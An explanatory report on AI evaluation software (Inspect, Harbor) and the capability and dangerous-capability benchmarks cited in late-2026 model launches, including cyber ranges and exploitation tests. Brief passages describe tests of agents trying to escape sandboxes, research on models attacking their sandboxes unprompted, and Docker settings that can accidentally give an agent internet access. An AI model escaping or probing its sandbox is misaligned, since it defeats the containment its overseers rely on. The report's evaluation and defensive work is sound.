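Harbor is a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. After the team released the benchmark, people began using its software for other purposes, such as building their own tests, improving prompts and training models. Harbor's *Core Concepts* presents the framework as a response to that demand.

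A Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. If the instruction is to repair a program, the script can check the repair by running the program instead of relying on the agent's account. Inspect's scorers can also run commands in the sandbox, so the two frameworks overlap considerably. The main difference is that Harbor's developers also designed it for training. Each attempt produces a reward, which model developers can use to improve the model. Harbor's support for training also makes it easy to train a model on tasks later used to test it, so developers have to keep training and test tasks separate.

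Harbor can run commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. It also has its own agent, Terminus-2, which gives every model the same single tool, a terminal session. Switching agents changes the harness and can also change the reasoning effort, since each agent uses its own default if the tester doesn't set one.

Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* describes Harbor as the official software for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It recommends that testers first run the benchmark's reference solutions. If these correct solutions fail, something is wrong with the installation, and a model's failures there would be weak evidence about its ability.

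Testers who prefer Inspect can run Harbor tasks through an add-on package, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

| Framework | Built for | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Questions, agents and behaviour tests on many models | Active; version 0.3.287 on 31 October 2026 |
| Harbor | Testing and training agents in containers | Active; daily development builds in September 2026 |
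| lm-evaluation-harness | Academic benchmarks, especially on open models | Updated in 2025; late 2026 unconfirmed |
| HELM | Comparing many models under the same conditions | Updated in 2025; late 2026 unconfirmed |
| OpenAI Evals | Tests contributed by outsiders | Late 2026 unconfirmed |
| simple-evals | Showing how OpenAI obtained its scores | No new models or results since July 2025 |
| Vivaria | METR's own agent tests | METR is replacing it with Inspect |

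### Who has moved to Inspect

Apollo Research switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, having already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it explains that sharing evaluations with partners had been painful because it had to rewrite them for each partner's software. It also saw little sense in every group solving the same problems, such as how to build a secure sandbox.

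Apollo hesitated to switch because a general framework is more complex than one built for a single team, and Apollo would have less say over its design. It also expected the move to take weeks and introduce new bugs. The developers helped win Apollo over by often answering difficult questions within hours and adding some features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

The UK AI Security Institute's later account of this decision is slightly too flattering. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, quotes Apollo as citing features that would have taken Apollo months to build, namely secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Apollo originally wrote that it *expected* Inspect to add such features, so it was relying on the developers' future work as well as the existing product.

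METR's previous platform, Vivaria, used a central server that all users shared, whereas Inspect used a command-line approach (METR, *Comparison with Inspect*, August 2024). Vivaria also let a person step in and choose an agent's next action. METR now recommends Inspect for new projects (METR, *Vivaria*). Vivaria still works and its code remains public, but METR is winding down development of new features.

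METR kept the advantages of a shared system by building Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations on cloud computers, collects the results in a database and lets staff browse them on a website. METR now uses Inspect for the parts that most testers need and maintains the parts that suit its own work.

These statements come from outside testers and don't show what software OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their own tests. A developer may well use private software. A benchmark's name doesn't identify the software either, since Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs in both Harbor and Inspect. Readers can identify the software only if the model card names it, and they also need the version to repeat the test.

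### The cost of testing agents

A question-and-answer runner can test whether a model knows how a cyberattack works, but to test whether the model can carry one out, a tester has to let it run commands, see the results and change its plan. The same applies to long programming tasks, which developers now sell their models to do. Testers therefore needed software that could give a model a computer to work on.

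That makes tests slower and increases the computing resources they need. An agent may need many turns to finish a task, and every command takes time. Harbor's developers recommend renting cloud sandboxes, and their example runs 32 attempts at once. Most evaluations in Inspect Evals need only half a gigabyte of free memory, but some that use Docker need up to 32 gigabytes. The maintainers suggest 100 gigabytes of disk space for the whole library.

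The set-up also takes more skill. UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook because, besides a framework, a team needs somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to the models, and computers to host the models. The institute says every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch.

Mistakes in the set-up can be dangerous. Inspect blocks the container's internet access if the tester supplies no Docker configuration. A supplied configuration replaces all of Inspect's settings, including the block, and Docker usually allows outgoing connections by default. A tester who only wanted to give the agent more memory could therefore put it online by accident. Even with the block in place, custom tools that run outside the container may reach the internet.

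For now, the UK AI Security Institute is mainly concerned about agents that damage its systems by accident. But it increasingly runs tests in which the agent is supposed to try to escape, and it is researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted. Its developers have therefore been making Inspect more secure. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) shows that since mid-October, Docker sandboxes by default can no longer write to folders on the tester's own machine.

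Agent tests are also harder to repeat exactly, because they depend on more things that can change. MLE-Bench's maintainers had to drop a competition about identifying whales because it was no longer available. A Docker image is the template for a container, and its label can point to different contents after the publisher releases an update. Inspect itself had eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. One fixed two scorers that had awarded full marks when the target was effectively empty. Another changed the order in which some tests present text and images, which the developers warned might shift scores.

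Testers can avoid many of these changes by locking everything they use to an exact version. That makes results easier to compare, but it also keeps old bugs in place and delays security updates. Delayed security updates are a more serious problem for agent tests than for question-and-answer tests, because an out-of-date container may be the only barrier between a capable model and the tester's machine.

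## Which public capability benchmarks do launch reports use now?

Most of the benchmarks in this autumn's launch reports give the model a terminal, some files or a set of business tools, and score the work it produces. Six of the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index allow tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In the other three, the model answers questions from memory or from a long document.

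The table below covers benchmarks from OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches since September, and others that Artificial Analysis runs itself. It leaves out launches by Meta, xAI and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the scores for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come from the list in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* or from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The Hindustan Times article also has the scores for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's September scores are each model's best at any reasoning effort. A dash marks an unconfirmed value.

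| Benchmark | Cited or run by | Tasks and scoring | Items | Best score found (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Artificial Analysis | 66; test script, pass or fail | Public | 67.6%, Fable 5.2, 9 Nov |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Artificial Analysis | 132; tests and a rubric | Private | 49.1%, Fable 5.2, 9 Nov |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Anthropic | – | – | 69.9%, Fable 5.2, 9 Nov |
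| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Artificial Analysis | 70; test script, pass or fail | Public | 74.6%, Mythos 5.2, 9 Nov; OpenAI claims a new high for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov |
| CritPt v2 | Artificial Analysis | 70, of which the index uses 40; grading server | Private | – |
| GDPval v2 | OpenAI | – | OpenAI's own | GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, 17 Nov |
| Agents' Last Exam | OpenAI | 122; partial credit | – | about 64.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov (calculated) |
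| AutomationBench | OpenAI, Anthropic, Artificial Analysis | 657 in Artificial Analysis' version; completion | Private in that version | 53.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon, Nov |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | OpenAI, Artificial Analysis | Work must meet every requirement | – | GPT-6.2 Astra, over twice Fable 5.2's pass rate, 17 Nov |
| AA-AnalystAgent | OpenAI, Artificial Analysis | Right on all five attempts | – | 62.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov |
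| Remote Labor Index | Anthropic | – | – | – |
| LifeVal | OpenAI | – | OpenAI's own | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | OpenAI | Partial credit | – | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Anthropic | Partial and strict | – | 89% partial, 55% strict, Fable 5.2, 9 Nov |
| HLE-Diamond | Artificial Analysis | 1,000; a model checks the answer | Public | – |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 3,000; accuracy and invented answers | Private | – |
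| RoboDojo | Anthropic | Control of a simulated robot | Public | 64.9%, Fable 5.2, 9 Nov |

Both companies also cite ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the harness has a large effect on the score.

### Public, private and in-house tests

Four of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index are public: Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which has questions about long documents. Anyone can check a public test for errors and rerun it. Developers can also train on it, deliberately or by accident.

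The other five tests are private, which makes contamination less likely. Readers can't inspect the questions, but Artificial Analysis can give the same ones to models from different companies, so readers can still compare the scores.

Outsiders can check less when a developer uses its own test. OpenAI describes GDPval v2 as internal, and it decides which models to run on it and which results to publish. It calls LifeVal, its test of challenging everyday tasks, "recently released", so outsiders may have more access to that one. But OpenAI still designed LifeVal and measured the scores in the launch post itself.

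The original GDPval was partly public. In September 2025, OpenAI released 220 of its 1,320 tasks.

A score reported under a benchmark's name may come from a different version of the test. GeekWeek reports a result for the everyday ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 on an internal version of BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Artificial Analysis adds "AA" to the names of its own versions of other people's tests, such as AutomationBench-AA and GDPval-AA.

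### Coding

A hypothetical task in Terminal-Bench 4.0's command-line format might ask an agent to fix a website that stopped working after an update. The test script would request several pages and check their contents. The agent could pass by restoring the old software or repairing the new version.

Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times and reports pass@1. Each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 scored 67.6%, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If Anthropic used the same 66 tasks, Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is less than one task, which is no basis for preferring it. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is about eight tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

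FrontierCode 2.0 uses automated tests and a model-graded rubric to judge whether maintainers would accept a change. Some of these checks are blocking, meaning a change that fails any of them scores zero.

Suppose the task is to fix how a calendar library handles time zones. The agent's fix works, but the agent also copied a long function from elsewhere in the project and reformatted a dozen unrelated files. The maintainers would probably send the change back. It would score zero on FrontierCode if the rubric treated either fault as blocking.

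This is closer to what a software company needs than a pass or fail, but it relies on a model's judgement of code quality. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check how often that judgement matches the maintainers'.

The prompt matters too. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 in September, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid excessive test files. OpenAI says that it didn't optimise the prompt for the test and that Codex, its coding product, uses a similar message. That makes the result a fair guide to Astra's performance in Codex. But the prompt also covers much of what a maintainer would look for, and a rival model tested without it gets no such guidance. Even with this prompt, Astra scored 53.3% on the benchmark's Main set, against 53.5% for Fable 5.

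How good a model looks can depend on the choice of benchmark. In the same September table, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, scored 73.8% on DeepSWE v1.1, and Astra scored 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Flash scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. A customer who saw only the DeepSWE scores would conclude that the two models were equally good at programming.

Scores on DeepSWE are also converging. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Flash, Astra and now Fable 5.2 all score between 72.7% and 74.3%. They may have reached the test's noise ceiling, or they may be equally good at this kind of work. Either way, DeepSWE scores are no longer much help in telling which of the five is best. The newer models' scores differ more on FrontierSWE v2, where Fable 5.2 scores 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%.

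### Science

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks from five scientific domains, in the same format as Terminal-Bench. In an invented example, the agent receives raw readings from a laboratory instrument, along with calibration measurements. It has to calculate the concentration of a chemical in each sample and save the results in a file. The test script then checks that each result is within a small margin of the correct value.

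Scores have risen fast. Fable 5 scored 21.4% in its June card, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September, and the 5.2 models reached 74.6% in November. OpenAI's scores rose similarly, from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Since two companies improved this much on the same test, the models probably did become more capable. But the tasks are public and easy to imitate, so some of the gain may come from training on similar exercises, and the improvement may not carry over to a laboratory's own data and software.

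The benchmark's current record depends on which score for GPT-6 Astra is right. OpenAI's September table lists 64.6%, while Hindustan Times gives 68.1% in its report on Anthropic's launch. OpenAI now says that GPT-6.2 Astra's 9-point gain sets a new high. Adding 9 points to the September score gives 73.6%, which is below Anthropic's 74.6%. Adding them to the higher score gives about 77%, which would support OpenAI's claim. OpenAI could also have left Anthropic's result out of the comparison, but that seems less likely eight days after Anthropic's launch.

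CritPt v2 tests research-level physics, and models answer with a number, a formula or a short Python function. In an invented example, a model might have to find a formula for the temperature at which a simplified magnet loses its magnetism. The benchmark's official server grades the answers, so testers don't need a copy of the solutions.

Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of 40 of CritPt's 70 problems, with five attempts at each. A correct formula is difficult to guess, so CritPt is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam. But the server grades only the final answer, and a model can occasionally reach the right formula through a faulty argument. Physicists would need to know how often that happens before relying on a model's derivations.

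OpenAI also cites the Vals Science Index. Its tasks include interpreting real biological data and running experiments to infer how a simulated system works. The experimental tasks require the model to decide what to measure next, which the other two tests, as described here, do not. OpenAI claims the highest score on this index as well.

### Office and professional work

In one task from the AA-AnalystAgent benchmark, the model has to find the right figures in the expenditure reports of California's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and calculate how much the programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes this task and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts.

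That is a stricter measure than pass@1. Astra may have answered each of the remaining questions correctly on anywhere from zero to four of the five attempts, so its pass@1 must lie between 62.5% and 92.5%. The stricter figure is more useful to someone who will ask a question once and act on the answer, because it gives no credit for questions the model gets right only some of the time.

Agents' Last Exam has 122 longer assignments, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes as realistic office tasks. OpenAI quotes a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly scores 5.2 points higher, or about 64.5% if OpenAI used the same measure both times. The company also claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2, but Fable's score covers only 113 of the tasks because the leaderboard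 excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

Partial credit can overstate how useful a piece of office work is. A financial report with nine correct sections and one badly wrong total may earn most of the points, but the client could lose money by using it.

Each task in the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA gives the model a detailed brief and a set of source documents, and the model has to produce a piece of work that meets every requirement. IBTimes UK reports that any material factual error results in a score of zero on the benchmark's main measure. If a hypothetical task asked for a memo on whether a tenant can end a lease early, a memo with sound reasoning but one made-up court case would score zero.

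A model can score very low on this kind of test even when most of its work is good. Suppose a brief has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about 36% of the time, or about 12% of the time if its chance of meeting each requirement is 90%.

Anthropic's card reports Legal Agent Benchmark scores of 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, where the card's percentages may not apply. But if Fable's pass rate on that version is near 7%, a model with twice that rate would still fail most assignments. I would want to see GPT-6.2 Astra's absolute score before letting it draft anything without a lawyer's review.

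AutomationBench covers routine business processes that run across several online services. In Artificial Analysis' version, the model works through the services' programming interfaces and gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail. For example, a hypothetical task might ask the model to record a customer's new address in the sales system and notify the account manager without contacting the customer. A model that did both jobs but also emailed the customer would score zero. This strict scoring makes sense for a tool that acts without supervision, since an unwanted email can't be undone.

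Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. Fable gained about nine points over Anthropic's previous best, which Mowshowitz attributes essentially to higher spending. A business that runs the same process thousands of times a day may care more about the cost than the gain.

On GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of business projects, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 points while using 22% fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol.

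The Remote Labor Index tests agents on the kind of projects that companies pay freelancers to do. Mowshowitz calls Fable 5.2's gain on it large and important, and thinks this result alone establishes that the model can handle tasks that used to be impossible. That may be too strong, since an earlier model could have failed some of the same projects because of its harness or a spending limit. Still, success on whole projects is better evidence of useful work than a slightly higher score on short exercises.

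The older Opus 5.5 still scores higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and on AA-Briefcase, a private test with 91 tasks. AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs, covering the quality of the analysis and presentation as well as success at the task, and turns the results into an Elo rating, as in chess. Mowshowitz points out that a judge assesses the finished work on both tests, so the scoring isn't fully objective. Opus may simply produce documents that the judge likes better. The result would still have some value in that case, because clients have preferences too, and Mowshowitz himself finds Opus better for editing.

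### Computer use

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer through its ordinary programs. A typical job, to judge by the uses OpenAI advertises, would be to copy details from an email into an online form and then add the appointment to a calendar. (This is again an invented example.)

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September and needed about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Both scores include credit for partly completed tasks. OpenAI used a subset that works without internet access, which makes the test easier to repeat but leaves out much of what people do on a computer.

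Partial credit makes a large difference in Anthropic's results on OSWorld 2.1, where Fable 5.2 scored 89% with it and 55% under strict scoring. The model therefore makes good progress on most tasks but fully completes only a little over half. The strict score is the relevant one for unattended work, while someone who plans to watch the model and finish the job by hand can use the partial-credit score.

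Fable's 89% and Astra's 72.6% are not comparable because the two companies used different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI also says that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for the OSWorld 2.0 result in its Fable 5.1 card.

### Knowledge

HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. The model answers in its own words without tools, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the key. As a made-up example, a knowledge question might ask which enzyme people with a certain rare disease lack.

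The ban on tools matters because the questions are public, and a model with web access might find an answer instead of working it out. In OpenAI's September table, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2% on the full exam with tools. Those scores measure research skills as well as knowledge and can't substitute for HLE-Diamond scores.

AA-Omniscience addresses the incentive to guess that ordinary scoring creates. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", a model should always guess. Artificial Analysis therefore reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which is how often the model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer.

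Suppose two models each answer 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly (60%). The first makes up answers to the other 1,200, while the second makes up answers to 300 and responds "I don't know" to 900. An accuracy table would rank them equally, although the second is much safer to consult.

The same behaviour can produce very different hallucination rates depending on the denominator, so anyone quoting a rate should say what it is a share of. The two models' rates are 40% and 10% of all questions, but 100% and 25% of the questions they didn't get right.

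### Robotics

Robot control is a new addition to the launch reports of general-purpose models. In RoboDojo, the model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that the frontier models used the same harness and that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically for robot control.

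The score more than doubled in about two months, which is striking, especially if Anthropic is right that Fable was not explicitly trained for some of the robotics tasks it can do. But a simulation leaves out worn motors, slippery objects and people who get in the way. Anthropic also published a video of real robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under Fable's control. The video shows that the model can do these tasks, but not how often it fails.

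### Which jobs should a benchmark include?

Designers of work benchmarks disagree about which tasks to choose. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam sample occupations across the economy. GDPx, a 206-task benchmark from November 2026, argues for concentrating on the fields where frontier models matter most.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the approach is broad because academic exams and coding contests leave out much of what people do at work, and earlier tests tied to economic value each covered a narrow domain. OpenAI selected 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on real work products, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan.

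OpenAI wanted evidence for the debate about how AI will affect society. Major technologies such as the internet took more than a decade to spread, so economic statistics would show AI's effects late. A broad test can indicate earlier which jobs AI might change. It also makes it harder for a developer to choose only the fields in which its models do well.

But GDPval covers 44 occupations, which leaves an average of 30 tasks for each, and only five of those are public. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can write nursing care plans would learn little from five examples, and even less from the average score across all occupations.

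A broad sample may also distinguish poorly between the best models. If several of them can already do much ordinary office work, tasks of that kind don't help to compare them. Anthropic's advice to customers supports this, since it recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and the sciences. Mowshowitz likewise expects Fable to be no better than Opus for most purposes. On this view, the 206 tasks in GDPx are more useful if they cover work where the choice of model makes a difference.

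The difficulty with the GDPx approach is that somebody has to decide where frontier models matter. A panel of programmers and financiers might well choose programming and finance, and the benchmark would then miss a model that transformed social work. GDP is a crude guide, but benchmark makers can't adjust it to suit themselves. A high score on a selective benchmark also can't support claims about work in general, though headline writers may well present it that way.

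GDPval also covers less of the economy than its name implies. It tests knowledge work in nine industries, so it omits most manual labour and all work in the smaller industries. A high score would not mean that a model could do most of the work in the economy.

The better choice depends on what the score is for. A government trying to anticipate job losses needs the broad sample, even if many of the tasks are easy, because companies are likely to automate easy tasks first. A bank choosing between Fable and Astra for financial modelling would get more from a few hundred difficult finance tasks. I think launch reports are mostly for readers like the bank, which favours GDPx, provided its makers publish their reasons for including each field.

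OpenAI itself may have moved in that direction. It describes GDPval v2 as involving long, complex projects and gives consulting, finance and design as examples. It is not clear from that description whether the test still includes nursing and customer support.

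## Which tests inform judgements about dangerous capabilities?

Most of the benchmarks in launch reports show customers what a model can do for them. A separate group of tests helps developers decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, or automate AI research. OpenAI's ratings for its flagship models rose twice in the second half of 2026:

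| Model | Card published | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | High | High | below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | High | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | High | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | High | Critical | High |

The July ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the November ones. Anthropic, which has its own thresholds, judged that Mythos 5.2 had crossed neither CB-2 (novel weapons) nor Autonomy Threat Model 2 (the acceleration of research).

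### Biology and chemistry

The older tests in this area are sets of questions. WMDP, from 2024, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but leaves out the most sensitive details. LAB-Bench, also from 2024, covers ordinary research skills such as reading figures and correcting laboratory protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, has questions about why virology experiments went wrong, which are meant to require practical experience.

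Developers still use some of these tests. Anthropic included VCT in its June assessment of CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 lists a virology troubleshooting test and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which was originally part of LAB-Bench. Open-ended questions are harder because the model can't pick the right answer from a list.

But in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any human specialist on all four of the organisation's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had. Low scores used to be fairly good evidence that a model couldn't help much with a weapon, but high scores are weaker evidence that it can, because explaining a failed experiment is easier than getting a beginner through a successful one. SecureBio therefore also tests whether models can carry out longer tasks, such as programming a laboratory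 robot or designing proteins with specialised software, and has its scientists question a version of the model that lacks the usual restrictions.

Refusals can also distort the scores. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists at approved organisations. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) as GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports both models' scores on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, which OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The 15-point gap is due much more to the models' different willingness to answer than to any difference in knowledge.

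OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises Rosalind's score from below OpenAI's indicative mark for High capability on the test, which is 80%, to 85.0%. The higher figure probably overstates what Rosalind knows, since the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong. For a safety decision, however, an overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate. After the adjustment, Rosalind passed the High mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

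Small differences in set-up also affect scores. On the same day, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio ran, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had web search during the original test, but the models it was compared with did not.

Finding out whether a model's knowledge helps people in a laboratory requires testing people in one. Hong and colleagues did this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and allowed one group to use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the difference is not meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have provided a modest benefit, but the trial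 was too small to confirm it.

This result is better evidence about novices than any question set, and it shows that high benchmark scores do not necessarily lead to laboratory success. But the participants used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, while CB-2 concerns work that normally needs rare experts. Anthropic therefore relied on its exercise with bacteriophage and rare-earth scenarios. Graders estimated that Mythos 5.2 saved the teams a lot of time, but every report scored poorly for feasibility. In the passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic concludes that the model is highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter.

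Mowshowitz doubts that this method will give advance warning when a later model overcomes these weaknesses. The doubt seems justified, because feasibility scores could stay low through several releases and then rise in a single one, and with so few teams, Anthropic might miss the first signs. The exercise also depends on estimates of how people would have done without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues measured this with a comparison group.

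Tests by OpenAI and Sequitur Research gave conflicting results on GPT-6.2 Astra's progress in biology, and the other results don't resolve the conflict. Mowshowitz reports that the model made a small net gain on OpenAI's Critical-level tests and that two leading experts found it weak overall at thinking up threats. The experts' view may be compatible with Sequitur's results, because a model can improve at carrying out research tasks while its ideas remain poor.

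OpenAI kept both GPT-6.2 models at High. It has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, by developing four representative scenarios for more detailed analysis.

### Cybersecurity

According to Help Net Security, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can discover unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. These abilities involve several skills, and the main tests cover different ones.

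Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery measures how well a model finds security flaws. The test has 1,829 items, so if they are independent, chance would move a score like Mythos 5.2's 89.6% by about 1.4 percentage points either way. The model's gain of about 11 points over Mythos 5.1 is therefore very unlikely to be luck. Contamination may explain part of the gain, because the answers are in a public catalogue. The test also stops once the model has found the flaw, so a high score doesn't show whether the model could exploit it.

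ExploitBench covers the next step, turning a known flaw into a working attack, and ExploitGym also tests exploitation. Anthropic used both in September, along with tests based on the Firefox browser and on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs. It reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on all four.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so later models cannot score higher. On OpenAI's internal version, which uses flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. That set has only 20 flaws, each worth five percentage points, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit to get these scores. Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% is consistent with contamination in the older test, but the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

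During the newer test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has disclosed to the maintainers. These are more direct evidence about the Critical threshold than the percentage is, because the threshold concerns whether a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, and Google has strong reasons to protect this software. Two cases are too few to show how reliably Astra can find such flaws.

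A real attacker also has to get from one machine to another. To test this, UK AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to work its way towards a goal. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a small company network with strengthened security controls. Its designers didn't plant a route through it, so the model has to find one that even they may not know about.

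GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 of 12 runs, and an infrastructure problem cut short the other. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy clearly separates Sol from the two newer models, but it is already saturated for those two. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in 20. Cost is more informative, since GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for about 60% less.

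A configuration error made the task easier than UK AISI intended. The models started with access to internal systems, though without login details, so they didn't have to get into the network first. The next version will test one starting point outside the network and one inside. UK AISI also points out that a real attacker would face the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and perhaps a security team that responds during the attack.

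This range came after OpenAI's decisions about the Astra models and supports them in hindsight, but the case for treating the models as Critical doesn't depend on it. A company whose network resembles the simulated one should assume that an intruder with an unrestricted model of this kind could get far into it without expert help.

### AI research

OpenAI's framework also covers models that could speed up the development of their successors. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI used five tests for GPT-6.2:

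| Test | OpenAI's category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial Stage | Find out from code and logs why an OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial Stage | Write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary Stage | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
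| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary Stage | Improve a trained model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary Stage | Train a model on competition data and make predictions for examples it hasn't seen |

All five tests have a clear goal. In the debugging test, someone already knows what went wrong. In the others, OpenAI can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes better predictions. The tests cover useful skills for a research engineer, but as described, none requires the model to choose a research question or decide that a project isn't worth continuing.

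MLE-Bench Revised is a revised version of *MLE-bench* (2024), which used competition leaderboards to award medals and checked for rule-breaking and plagiarism. In the revised test, OpenAI ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions, so its percentage scores can't be directly compared with medal results from the original.

The NanoGPT result impressed Mowshowitz most. He calls it a huge jump and treats it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from barely useful to very useful on a task.

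A public test of the same kind shows how much such results depend on how long a model works. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let 18 models work on a NanoGPT "speedrun", in which people had already set a record for training a small model efficiently. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, against 53.6% for Opus 5 and 35.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fable worked for 8.7 days and, judging by the company's figures, had closed only about 41% of the gap after the first 24 hours.

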